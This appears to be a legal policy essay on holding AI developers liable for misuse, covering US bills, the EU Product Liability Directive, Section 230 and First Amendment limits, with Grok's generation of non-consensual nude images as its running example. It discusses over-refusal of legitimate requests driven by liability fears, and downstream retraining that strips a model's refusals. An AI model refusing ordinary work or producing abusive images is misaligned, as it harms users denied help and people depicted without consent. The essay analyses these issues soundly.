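Two bills in the US Congress take opposite approaches to developer liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. That would settle the dispute over whether software is a product, though plaintiffs would still have to prove that a defect caused their harm. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided the developers publish certain information about them. It is aimed at professional mistakes and would give little protection to a company whose model generates fake nude images of strangers.

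EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so it does not cover the images Grok made last winter.

The directive gives victims of AI misuse mixed prospects. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability just because a third party's act also contributed to the damage, which helps a victim whose abuser used a defective model. But courts judge defects by reasonably foreseeable use, and the directive's preamble extends this only to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". A manufacturer could argue that making fake nudes of a colleague is unreasonable. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage. A woman with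 a medically recognised psychological injury could claim, but one who had lost only her privacy could not, nor could a fraud victim who had lost only money.

### Objections to holding developers liable

Howard and Ng fear that liability would stop people from publishing models. A lawsuit could ruin a small team even if the team won. Limiting liability to defaults removes part of this threat, because developers are judged on the model as published and don't have to guarantee what others do with it. If a determined user stripped out the refusals, a more cautious default would not have prevented the harm, so the claim should fail.

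A plaintiff might then argue that the only safe design was to keep the weights private. Courts should be wary of that argument, because accepting it would make the developer liable for the model's ability after all. Such liability may be justified for a model that could help someone kill thousands, but legislators are better suited to decide that than a jury hearing a case about one injury. The EU directive is cautious and exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity.

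Liability may also make developers refuse too much. A company pays damages when its model helps a criminal but rarely when it wrongly turns away a biologist, so it may refuse both. Courts applying the negligence test should count the biologist's loss as part of the burden of precaution, which would give the company a defence when it helps with requests that are nearly always innocent. The company might still be tempted to refuse those requests to avoid going to court.

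#### Developers who would rather not know

Narayanan and Kapoor warned that a company may avoid looking for misuse it cannot prevent. Liability could make this worse, because an internal report in which the company predicted the harm would help a plaintiff's case. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way to count the abusive images made with Grok's separate app and website. A company that doesn't keep such counts has fewer damaging figures to hand over if it is sued.

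Negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have known, so a developer cannot escape liability merely by not knowing about a danger. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. Under the EU directive, courts must also presume that a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered. The incentive to stay ignorant is harder to remove from punitive damages, which often do depend on what the company knew. Courts could reduce that incentive by giving companies credit for testing thoroughly and acting on the results.

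#### Speech

American law protects online services and speakers in ways it doesn't protect carmakers. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating a service as the publisher of material that someone else provides. According to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*, a California judge relied on it to dismiss a suit that accused Google of advertising its app store as safe when it contained many scam apps. The plaintiffs may amend their claims, which resemble Virginia's argument about misleading assurances. xAI will find it harder to call the pictures someone else's material, because Grok itself generated them, whereas other people made the scam apps.

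Section 230 doesn't block every claim about design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously, because the claim concerned Snap's own product, not its users' posts.

The First Amendment could be a bigger obstacle. A rule that made models refuse to write persuasive emails would burden a lot of lawful speech, and courts would probably strike it down even if it passed a cost-benefit test. Sexual images of real people made without their consent are a much narrower category, and federal law already bans publishing them. Courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as protected speech at all. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's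 words were speech, and allowed claims about the product's design to proceed.

#### Changes made downstream

Many companies build products on other developers' models. If one of them retrains a model to stop refusing and sells it as an undressing app, the original developer can fairly say that the model it released was safe by default. Product liability law usually judges a product as it was when it left the maker's control. The EU directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control as the manufacturer of the modified version, so the app's seller would count as the manufacturer of the retrained model.

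The developer's position is weaker when it provides the setting that lets a business turn off refusals, because it chose to offer that setting and can choose who gets it. A court could then ask whether the developer should have checked the business's purpose first. xAI can't blame another business for the pictures that Grok's account posted on X, because xAI runs that account itself.
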